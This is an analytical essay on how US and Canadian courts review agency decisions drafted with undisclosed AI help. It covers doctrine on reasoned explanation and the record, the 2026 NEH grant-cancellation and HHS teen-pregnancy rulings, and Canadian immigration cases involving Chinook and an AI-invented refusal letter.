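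The standard test for an agency's explanation comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road-safety agency had repealed a requirement that new cars have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. Carmakers planned to comply mostly with belts that passengers could detach, so the agency doubted that the requirement would save many lives. The Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary because, even if the agency was right about the belts, it had never considered requiring airbags.

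The Court also said that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to be a product of expertise. If the model left the engineers' three-year proposal out of the boiler preamble, the agency has made much the same mistake as the road-safety agency. The engineers know what they sent and can see that the agency didn't answer it, so the tenants should win without ever learning about the model.

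That check protects organised commenters best. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, observe that industry and interest groups use comments mainly to preserve arguments for litigation. A tenant who sent two paragraphs about a faulty boiler is unlikely to search the preamble for a reply, and even less likely to sue. Agencies' current tools may not help the tenant either. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. But rulemaking isn't a vote, and an agency can't learn from the number of opponents which letter contains an argument it has to answer.

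A draft can also cover every issue without any analysis behind it. Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. When asked whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit on ozone in outdoor air, ChatGPT recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave plausible reasons. Coglianese argues that an administrator who cited this answer as the sole basis for a rule would lose in court, because the agency has to review the evidence, compare alternatives and forecast the effects of each.

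An agency could justify relying on AI for some tasks by validating it. If software does the same job thousands of times, the agency can count how often it gets the answer right. Coglianese thinks that deliberately ignoring a tool that had proved better than people would itself be arbitrary. But the EPA sets essentially one national limit per pollutant, so it has no such track record to check and would still have to do the usual analysis.

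This argument is convincing for an agency that cites a chatbot. But an agency that hides its use of AI will print the model's reasons as its own, with references to real documents in the record. The court would then have to notice that nobody did the analysis the preamble describes, even though current models can write such analysis well.

In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem argues that an agency relying on a commercial AI model can't know whether it has considered factors that Congress forbade, one of the errors on the *State Farm* list. The Clean Air Act, for example, doesn't allow the EPA to consider costs when it sets its ozone limit. Companies train commercial models on huge amounts of internet text, which surely includes many complaints about what ozone limits cost. Nobody at the EPA could tell whether those complaints influenced the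 model's figure of 60, and the vendor's licence may keep the training data secret.

One reply is that officials also come across arguments they may not use, in newspapers for example, and that the legal test is what an agency relied on. Salem answers that courts tolerate hidden motives in people because they have no alternative, whereas an agency can choose not to use a model. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower laws protect staff who speak up. I think Salem's objection is strong when a model chooses the number or picks which rules to repeal. It is weaker when officials have chosen and a model writes the explanation, because a reader can check each argument in a preamble against the statute.

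### Whether the person who signs has to consider the comments

The *Morgan* cases began with a Depression-era order that capped the fees of livestock brokers at the Kansas City stockyards. The brokers complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that this, if true, would invalidate the order, because "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it himself.

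The Secretary then testified that he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift, read the brokers' briefs and talked to his staff. In 1938 the Court declined to decide whether this was enough, saying that judges shouldn't probe his mental processes. It still struck down the order, because the Secretary had adopted findings drafted by the officials who prosecuted the case, after discussing them in private, and the brokers never had a proper chance to respond. The Court compared this to a judge who lets one side's lawyer write the findings in secret. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court said that the Secretary should never have been questioned about how he studied the record.

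So an official must consider the evidence, but a challenger usually can't ask whether they did. In the boiler repeal, the duty to consider evidence favours the tenants, because someone with authority has to consider the public's comments. However, their lawyer can't ask the head of the agency how many comments she read, or whether she read the preamble.

Like *Jefferson*, the 1938 ruling is only a partial precedent against secret AI drafts, because one side in the dispute had drafted the findings. The case, which concerned stockyards, also required a hearing much like a trial. Notice-and-comment rulemaking has long relied on help, because no agency head can personally read 8,000 letters. Coglianese told a panel in July 2026 that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new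 transparency questions* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, has said that an official who relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries of public comments may breach the duty to consider those comments. Ascher and Lewis think an AI model's summaries could break this rule, though they admit its scope is far from clear. They also cite the DOGE plan for AI-assisted deregulation, which allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI proposal and a hundredth of a second per comment. At that rate, reviewing the 40,500 comments that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) received on a recent rule about federal employees' job protections would take under seven minutes.

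Ascher and Lewis also rely on the principle that officials may not prejudge a rule. A court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", but they know of no case in which anyone has met that standard. The Supreme Court has also refused to read a general duty of open-mindedness into the statute. A prompt might meet the standard more easily than a person. Aida gives the example of an agency that tells a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A model is less likely than an employee to question that instruction. However, the tenants would need to see the prompt to argue this.

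### Why a court seldom sees the model

Courts apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their duty unless someone produces clear evidence that they didn't. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court explained the limits of this presumption. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if no feasible and prudent alternative existed, and he hadn't explained why none did. The government offered affidavits that officials had written for the lawsuit.

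In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected affidavits prepared for the litigation as after-the-fact justifications and ordered a review of the full record that the Secretary of Transportation had before him when he decided. The trial judge could question officials if the record didn't explain the decision. But if an agency made formal findings at the time, a judge may question officials only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior."

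This gives an AI draft a legal benefit unrelated to its quality. Judges are most willing to question officials when an agency has explained little, and a model makes it easy to write a long explanation. The boiler agency's 60 pages would help keep its staff from having to testify.

Plaintiffs got past these protections in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since taking office, that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it, and that the Voting Rights Act came up late in the process. The Supreme Court found the decision itself reasonable on the evidence but still sent the matter back because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

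This case is the best authority for the view that a rule can look sound on paper and still be unlawful. But the plaintiffs won partly because the government itself added a memo to the record in which Ross gave a different account of how the question originated. The trial judge then ordered the release of more documents and allowed the plaintiffs to question officials, but the Supreme Court blocked them from questioning Ross.

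AI drafting wouldn't in itself make a reason contrived. The Court accepted that officials arrive with policies in mind and work with staff lawyers to find legal support for them, and asking a model for that support looks much the same. It would be different if the agency's head wanted to repeal the boiler rule as a favour to landlords and told a model to think of a respectable reason. If the prompt recorded both the real reason and the request for a false one, it might be stronger evidence of pretext than Ross left.

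### Whether prompts and outputs belong in the record

An agency facing a lawsuit assembles the administrative record itself and certifies it to the court. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes this record from the public docket, the part of an agency's rulemaking file that anyone can read. Both can omit material that affected the rule.

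The main reason is the deliberative process privilege, which lets an agency withhold documents that came before a decision and formed part of the discussion about it, so that staff can give frank advice. The Freedom of Information Act has a matching exemption for internal memos. The D.C. Circuit normally treats such documents as outside the administrative record, so the agency doesn't even have to list them.

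An agency would probably claim the deliberative process privilege for both its prompts and the model's drafts. The privilege is meant to protect frank discussion, and that reason fits the prompts better. An official who expects a court to read the prompts may stop asking a model where the agency's case is weak. That concern doesn't apply to the model, which has no career to protect, but publishing its answers would often reveal the questions. Courts don't appear to have settled whether the privilege covers prompts or drafts.

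The case for disclosure is strongest when an agency relies on AI for facts. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit faulted the EPA for basing limits on cement-plant dust on tests whose details the industry hadn't seen in time to comment. Later rulings require agencies to release, before the comment period ends, the technical studies and staff reports they rely on. If the boiler agency had used an AI model's estimate of how many poisonings inspections prevent, it should have published the estimate. Ascher points out in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that courts also expect agencies to explain the assumptions of computer models they use to make predictions.

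Using AI to sort comments and draft replies is different, because the public can already read the comments. Crews, in *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*, concludes that the *Portland Cement* duty probably doesn't cover those uses, and that extending it to prompts would go beyond existing law. He also warns that asking the current Supreme Court to extend the duty might lead it to abolish the duty instead. Brett Kavanaugh wrote as a D.C. Circuit judge that the doctrine has no basis in the statute's text. It also fits badly with *Vermont Yankee* (1978), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop inventing procedures for agencies.

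In June 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted a recommendation on a similar problem, the advice one agency gives another during the drafting of a rule. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) advises agencies deciding whether to disclose such advice to consider whether it informed the rule, whether it contained important facts, and whether it merely repeats what is already public. An agency that keeps the advice private should still explain the key insights it took from it. The recommendation wasn't written with chatbots in mind, but its approach seems sensible for them too. The agency would put the model's poisoning estimate in the record and explain how it had used the model to sort comments, but it would leave out the model's repeated rewrites of a paragraph.

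If a prompt has been deleted, nobody can add it to the record that a court reviews. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers inputs, outputs and audit trails, and lets agencies dispose of AI-related federal records only under a schedule that the Archives has approved. But the Federal Records Act governs only what agencies keep and doesn't determine what they show a court, so at most it makes a prompt more likely to still exist when a judge asks for it.

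### The boiler repeal in court

The judge would receive the proposal, the 8,000 comments, the studies the agency cited, and the final rule with its preamble. She wouldn't normally see the prompts, the model's summaries or its first draft, and she couldn't tell that staff had spent only an afternoon on the text.

If the preamble ignores the engineers' proposal or misreads the poisoning study, the judge can set the repeal aside, which restores the inspections, and send it back to the agency. She may instead send it back but leave the repeal in force, after weighing how serious the fault is against the disruption of restoring the old rule. In either case, the model's role would probably never come up.

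If the agency answers the engineers competently in the preamble and cites the study correctly, the tenants will probably lose, even if nobody at the agency read the engineers' letter. Under the presumption of regularity, courts presume that the agency gave the letter the consideration that section 553 requires.

The third possibility is that a staff member leaks the prompts, which told the model to defend the repeal and reject every criticism. The tenants could then argue that they had made the strong showing that *Overton Park* requires. The judge could order the agency to complete the record and allow the tenants to question its staff, though probably not its head. If she found that nobody had considered the comments, she could set the repeal aside on that ground alone. The agency couldn't easily blame the software either. In May 2026, a federal court ruled that ChatGPT's classifications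 of humanities grants were the government's own once officials had adopted them (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

Even then, the tenants would win only a remand. *Vermont Yankee* would probably stop the judge from forbidding the agency to use AI the next time, and *Chenery* allows the agency to reach the same result with better reasons. The agency could give the judge's opinion to the model and have a new preamble by the evening. A remand used to take up months of an agency's experts' time, which gave the agency some reason to explain itself properly in the first place. That deterrent weakens as drafting takes less time. Delay can still matter, as it did after the census ruling, when the administration ran out of time and dropped the citizenship question.

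### Does the law require a person to have thought about it?

Scholars disagree about the boiler repeal with the competent preamble. Ascher and Lewis argue that the statute requires substantive human involvement, so an agency that rubber-stamps a model's output acts unlawfully however good the output is. They want agencies to explain how they chose, prompted and checked the model. They present their analysis as provisional and limit it to the extreme case, in which a model does nearly everything. They leave milder uses for later work, and the afternoon of light editing falls somewhere between the two. Ascher elsewhere calls the argument against rubber-stamping reasonable but untested.

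Jones and Ünel, also writing in the Notice & Comment symposium, think a court is unlikely to look into an agency's use of AI if the rule itself weighs the evidence, answers the important comments and explains the decision coherently, unless something else makes a judge suspect that the agency relied on AI too much. They also think that learning about the use of AI could lead a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons to rule against it. They advise agencies to consider alternatives, because an agency that asks a model for three possible standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and then picks one is in a stronger legal position than an agency that adopts the only standard the model proposed.

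The advocacy group Public Citizen takes the strictest position, opposing AI at every stage of rulemaking. Writing for the group in *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry argues that checking a model's work, including what it left out, would probably take longer than having experts do the work. That may be true of a scientific record, but it is less plausible for sorting thousands of form letters.

I think Jones and Ünel are right about what courts will do, and Ascher and Lewis are right about what the statute requires. Crews expects today's judges to respond to any new demand on agencies by asking where the statute requires it. A duty to disclose prompts has no good basis in the text, but a duty to consider comments does, because section 553 includes the words "after consideration". A court that takes those words literally should find the boiler repeal unlawful if nobody considered the comments.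 But the tenants would have trouble proving that nobody did, because the presumption of regularity, the privilege and *Morgan* together keep the evidence from them.

Demanding that agencies explain how they prompted an AI model seems excessive when the model only wrote prose. Courts require agencies to explain a pollution model because readers can't otherwise check the number the rule depends on. But readers can check the arguments in a rule's preamble without knowing who drafted them. The demand makes more sense when an AI model summarised the public comments, because officials can't address points they never saw.

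*A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, Dooling and Ascher's summary of the debate in Notice & Comment, leaves open whether agencies must explain how their staff actually reasoned or only need a justification that looks plausible. The census case best supports the first answer, but nobody yet knows whether courts would extend it to a preamble that no official had thought through.

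### What official guidance covers

Crews would rather let agencies develop their own customs for disclosing AI use and have courts enforce those customs once they are established. His example is the length of comment periods, which section 553 doesn't specify. ACUS recommended at least 30 days, agencies generally complied, and courts now use that figure as a benchmark. Dooling and Ascher ask what happens in the meantime, and what happens if bad habits take hold first. Another difficulty is that agencies can hardly develop a custom of disclosure while keeping their AI use to themselves.

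The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has so far offered general principles and advice on related subjects. It has said that agencies might use transparency to make their AI systems more legitimate and easier to review, and has recommended practices for using AI to find outdated rules. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) covers algorithms in enforcement. A recommendation on preambles, adopted in June 2026, advises agencies to explain how they evaluated the rulemaking record and reached their decisions. An agency that took this advice seriously would have to mention that it had used a model to read the comments, but ACUS recommendations are not binding.

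The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can instruct agencies, but its main documents on AI deal with other matters. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) covers the yearly inventory of AI uses that Congress and the president require. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) concerns buying language models. It gave agencies until March 2026 to write its principles into their purchasing policies and set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. The boiler agency could comply with both documents and still publish its preamble without mentioning the model.

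For now, members of the public can ask agencies about their AI use. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, commented on OPM's proposed rule about job protections, asking whether OPM had used AI, which product, with what prompts, and how staff had checked the outputs. Ascher concedes that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use, but thinks an agency must at least give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure. An agency that wants to hide its AI use is then in a more awkward position than if nobody had asked. If it denies using a model and someone later leaks the prompts, challengers can offer the false statement in the Federal Register as evidence of bad faith.

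## Two 2026 rulings on agency decisions made with AI

In 2026, two federal trial judges ruled on agency decisions that involved AI, or probably did. In May, a judge in New York struck down the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants after the plaintiffs learned that an official had used ChatGPT to write reasons for the cancellations. In August, a judge in Washington blocked new conditions on grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, and remarked that the government had cited studies that seemed not to exist.

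### How officials cancelled the humanities grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support research, archives, exhibitions and similar work. Outside experts review each application, staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chair decides. Grant cancellations were so rare that an official with about two decades at the agency could remember only a couple, both after the recipient had broken the grant's terms. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to work out how the agency came to cancel nearly all its grants at once (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

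In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice, and to stop funding what he called gender ideology. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to these subjects. The review produced a list but no cancellations.

On March 12, two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or on grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". He then turned to the grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project, asked "Does the following relate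 at all to DEI?", and told it to begin with yes or no and explain in fewer than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

One project was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes. Its stated reason was that the industry had influenced municipal officials to favour plastics, which has no evident connection to DEI. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a Texas programme in which veterans would read and discuss books about war.

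McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that the two men wanted grounds for cancelling grants and had supplied them. The Texas answer suggests that ChatGPT wasn't simply agreeing with them. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the results. Fox had asked whether each project related to DEI "at all", and much of the humanities relates to some group's history or culture.

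Fox pasted the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Neither McDonald nor the public was told that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On April 1, McDonald emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

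ChatGPT's answers probably determined the outcome for few grants. About 1,477 grants went on the lists for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. Officials had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI and cancelled roughly 420 others without that label. If the figures cover the same set of grants, about nine in ten of those without the label lost their money anyway. The two men had decided to cancel nearly everything, and ChatGPT mostly supplied a written reason.

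### What the letters left out

The recipients never saw those reasons. Between April 1 and April 3, DOGE emailed them nearly identical notices from an account outside the NEH. DOGE staff typed McDonald's name at the bottom. The notices told recipients that their grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and that it materially failed to comply with its terms. They cited an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy and did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or the project's subject.

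The spreadsheet gave a separate reason, however poor, for each labelled project, while the notice gave everyone the same reasons. One of the notice's reasons was baseless, because DOGE hadn't checked whether anyone had broken the terms of a grant. The plastics historian could have answered the real reason in a sentence, but the notice gave no hint of it. In May 2025 DOGE announced on X that it had cancelled the grants and that future ones would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", so part of the explanation became public within weeks, but the use of ChatGPT stayed hidden until the lawsuit.

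The use of ChatGPT came out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Plaintiffs who challenge an agency's decision usually get only the administrative record. The government filed 27 documents as that record, all from the NEH, and none described how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record, ordered the government to complete it, and allowed discovery. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which included the first evidence of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

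In an earlier ruling, before discovery, McMahon had found that the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech, but not on their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority. They won the legal authority claim once they had the emails and testimony. They added their claim of racial and other discrimination only after discovery, relying mainly on the keyword lists and ChatGPT's rationales.

This was possible because the officials had explained almost nothing and Fox had kept the prompt and ChatGPT's answers in spreadsheets. Other challengers can't count on either. If Fox had asked ChatGPT for a plausible page about each project and put those pages in the file, the plaintiffs would probably have had a harder time getting discovery. The officials' messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, were gone. McMahon refused to penalise the government for losing them, since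 the plaintiffs had won without them and had not proved that anyone meant to withhold evidence from them. An official who read ChatGPT's answers on a phone and typed up the reasons afterwards might have left no record of ChatGPT's role.

The plaintiffs were also unusually well equipped to sue. They included three national scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, which represents more than 14,000 writers. Even so, the case took a year from complaint to judgment. Several individual plaintiffs had lost grants of $60,000 or less, too little to pay for a lawsuit on this scale.

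### What the court decided about the grants

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds, listed in Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants. Congress gave authority over them to the agency's chair, and the executive orders that created DOGE gave it only an advisory role. The government argued that McDonald had made the decision, since his name was on the notices. McMahon looked at who had drawn up the lists, who had overruled the objections and who had sent the letters, and called McDonald's signature a fig leaf.

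The cancellations also violated the First Amendment, because the grants paid for private people's speech and the government withdrew them after associating the projects with a viewpoint it disliked or with the previous administration. They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection as well, because officials used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. The two veterans' projects were among her examples.

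The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, but McMahon did not decide that claim. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the government to a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders suggesting that challenges to cancelled grants under the Administrative Procedure Act may belong there too. The Authors Guild conceded that those orders appeared to block its claim, and reserved the point for appeal. McMahon could give the same relief on the other three grounds, so she left the claim until the Supreme Court gives a full ruling. ACLS, one of the winning associations, reports success "on all counts" in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). That is fair for the counts it had left, since by then only the Authors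 Guild still had a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act.

McMahon had less patience with the government lawyers' suggestion that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination by viewpoint. She compared it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and copied out the answers, and the government couldn't name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared the grant. She noted that lawyers whom courts have punished for citing invented cases could have offered the same excuse. Fox had also defended the results under oath, agreeing that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust was DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

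Her rule is that classifications the government adopts from an AI system are the government's own for constitutional purposes. Officials therefore can't excuse a classification by blaming the AI, but the rule doesn't require them to have thought about what they adopt. DOGE's failure to review the rationales was part of her reason for attributing them to the government. Someone who holds the process view would draw nearly the opposite conclusion from that failure, that a sentence nobody examined isn't anybody's reason. The two conclusions can be reconciled because responsibility for a harm and the quality of a justification are different questions, and she ruled only on responsibility.

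The ruling also doesn't forbid agencies to use ChatGPT or require them to disclose that they have. If McDonald had typed the question himself and believed the answers, McMahon would not have found that DOGE had usurped his authority, but the two constitutional violations would have remained. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices, to notify the recipients of her ruling, and not to cancel the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay out the money. Because McMahon is a trial judge, her decision can persuade other courts but doesn't bind them.

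### The teen pregnancy grants

In *Hennepin County v. Department of Health and Human Services*, the suspicion of AI use arose without any testimony. Since 2010 Congress has paid for local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to testing new ones. On June 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications on new terms. Recipients would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", and could not "normalize" sexual activity among minors. HHS defined body literacy as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later it cancelled nearly all the existing grants, which were due to run until 2028.

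Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education group sued in July. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), issued on August 19, Judge Christopher Cooper found the new policy likely to be arbitrary and capricious. HHS had not rebutted evidence that programmes teaching only abstinence are generally ineffective, and had acknowledged in its own invitations that there was almost no evidence for the body-literacy approach. It had also not explained why it was imposing these and other conditions on a programme that Congress had designed to fund a range of proven methods. HHS had some warning, because in October 2025 another judge had struck down an earlier version of several of the conditions, partly for lack of any reasoned explanation.

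HHS had cited public health studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them. Public Citizen, which supported the plaintiffs' side, also quotes the opinion, in which the judge called this "a hallmark of AI generated citations". The remark suggests that HHS used AI but is not a finding that it did. The nonexistent studies are a stronger clue than the misdescribed ones, since people often misdescribe real studies without using AI.

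HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) leads with the missing studies, as if the ruling rested on them, but Cooper doesn't mention them in the summary of his reasons at the start of the opinion. The headline also slightly overstates what the ruling did for the grants. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) bars HHS from carrying out the new policy, including the invitations to apply, until a final ruling, but it does not order HHS to restore the grants it had already cancelled.

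The reason was again the Tucker Act. In a 2025 emergency order, the Supreme Court had left in place a trial judge's ruling against an agency's grant guidance but suspended the same judge's ruling against the cancellations made under it. Cooper divided his case the same way because it was unclear whether he had jurisdiction over the cancellations. He also left the plaintiffs' free-speech claim for later and warned that his conclusions might change, since he had reached them quickly and without a full administrative record. In September, according to the filings listed by Georgetown Law, the plaintiffs asked him to order HHS to keep the money, presumably because it might otherwise be spent or lapse before the case ended.

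HealthDay notes that federal health policy had rested on suspected AI citations before. In May 2025 a presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS checked its references and found seven studies that didn't exist. An epidemiologist named as the author of one of them said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed the errors on formatting and issued a corrected version. Unlike grant conditions, which can hurt organizations that have lawyers, the report bound nobody, so it gave no one an obvious reason to sue, and the checking fell to journalists.

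### If the citations had been real

Neither judge ruled on whether reasons written by AI can satisfy the arbitrary-and-capricious test. In the NEH case, testimony proved that AI was used, but McMahon didn't apply the test. In the Hennepin case, Cooper applied it without needing to know whether a person or an AI had written the documents, because a nonexistent study can't support a decision either way.

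If every study HHS cited had been real and had supported the point, the plaintiffs would probably still have won their injunction, because the wording of the statute and the lack of evidence for body literacy would have been the same. But they would not have had a striking example of carelessness, and the judge would have had no reason to mention AI.

HHS's conditions would have been harder to challenge if the department had used AI more capably. Cooper noted that the evidence before him didn't settle whether teaching only abstinence might work for particular age groups or communities. HHS could have asked a current model to search the published research for such groups and draft an explanation that acknowledged the change of course, gave reasons for it, and answered the counties' likely objections. The conditions would then have been explained, and the dispute would have moved to how to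 read the studies, where judges give agencies more room. The plaintiffs would have had to rely mainly on the statute. They might still have won, because a better explanation can't make an untested programme "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". But a policy under a looser statute could survive, as the boiler repeal with the competent preamble probably would.

The references to nonexistent studies may matter most because they give the plaintiffs an argument for asking who wrote the document, with what tool, and whether anyone read it before HHS published it. They may still fall short of the strong showing that *Overton Park* demands.

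## The duty to give reasons in other legal systems

American courts rarely let a challenger ask how an official reached a decision. Courts in Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union start from different rules, so a challenge to the same undisclosed AI draft could end differently in each. Suppose an immigration officer gives a student's permit application to a language model, which reads it and drafts a refusal. The officer skims the draft, changes a few words and signs. He never opens the student's four-page study plan, and the letter doesn't mention the model.

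### Canada

In Canada, the outcome would depend on the letter. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019) made reasonableness the usual test for courts reviewing officials' decisions. Judges start with the reasons the official gave and ask whether they are logical and fit the law and the evidence. The Federal Court of Canada (2024), which hears immigration cases, quotes the Supreme Court's description of reasons as the "primary mechanism by which administrative decision makers show their decisions are reasonable". The minister's lawyers can't supply missing reasons later, much as under *Chenery* in the United States. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports this rule in a student-visa case.

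Most of the Canadian challenges concern templates rather than language models. Since 2018 the immigration department has used Chinook, an Excel-based program that displays an applicant's details in columns and offers ready-made refusal reasons for the officer to adapt. The department says Chinook contains no AI. Applicants have complained that it lets an officer refuse people without reading what they sent, an objection that applies equally to AI.

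That complaint fails when applicants make it in general terms. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that AI had made the decision. According to the passage that BC Injury Law quotes, the judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) adds that the court didn't think the use of AI made a decision reasonable or unreasonable. The applicant in *Raja* (2023) lost because he couldn't show that Chinook had made the officer miss anything.

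Applicants do better when they attack the reasons themselves. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate. The judge said that boilerplate is acceptable if the court can still tell that the officer considered the facts and why the officer refused the application, but found these reasons illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi* (2023), the same judge overturned a refusal that barely addressed the applicant's study plan, and warned that officers may make unreasonable decisions if a tool shows them a truncated view of an application.

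The fullest ruling is *Mehrara* (2024), whose facts are close to the hypothetical student's. Fatemah Mehrara had run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and a Canadian university had accepted her for a master's degree in management. The officer saw no "logical progression" in her plans and doubted she would go home. Her lawyers filed 1,105 pages about Chinook and related software and asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers had considered all the evidence.

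Justice Michael Battista refused, holding that an officer's working notes in Chinook show what the officer was thinking, and that "thoughts are only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to a review of reasons. But he overturned the officer's refusal because Mehrara had explained in her study plan how the degree related to her career, and the officer hadn't explained why that wasn't good enough.

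So if the model's letter doesn't address the study plan, the student should win in Canada without learning about the model. If the letter discusses the plan page by page and gives sensible grounds for doubting it, she will probably lose, although the officer never read the plan. Her one possible argument is that Battista relied on evidence that Chinook doesn't rework or characterise the evidence, whereas a language model that writes a refusal does both. He also said that the department's daily deletion of everything Chinook generated "may not reflect best practice".

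Deletion matters because applicants must prove that the software affected their case. Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that they often can't get the information they need to do that. The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about a file in which the refusal reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The match is some evidence that the software affected the decision, but an officer might have read the file first and pressed one button at the end.

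Canada's first known refusal letter to mention generative AI became public in early 2026. Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, had based her application on her work in Canada, but the letter described her job as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. According to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the Toronto Star, the letter included a disclaimer that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the department reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider.

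Either nobody checked the job description or the reviewer missed the mistake about robots, so a signed assurance of human review is weak evidence that the review was any good. Adé could spot the mistake because it was about her own work. She would have had much more trouble spotting an invented fact about something else, such as the demand for immunologists.

Tribunals have made similar errors. In November 2026 the Federal Court found that an adjudicator's "phantom" citation undermined a decision to take away a man's refugee status (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). A court reviewing the text of a decision doesn't need to know whether a language model invented the citation.

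### Australia

Australia's best-known case on computer-generated letters concerns whether a letter that nobody thought through records a decision at all. That question is more basic than whether the reasons are good enough.

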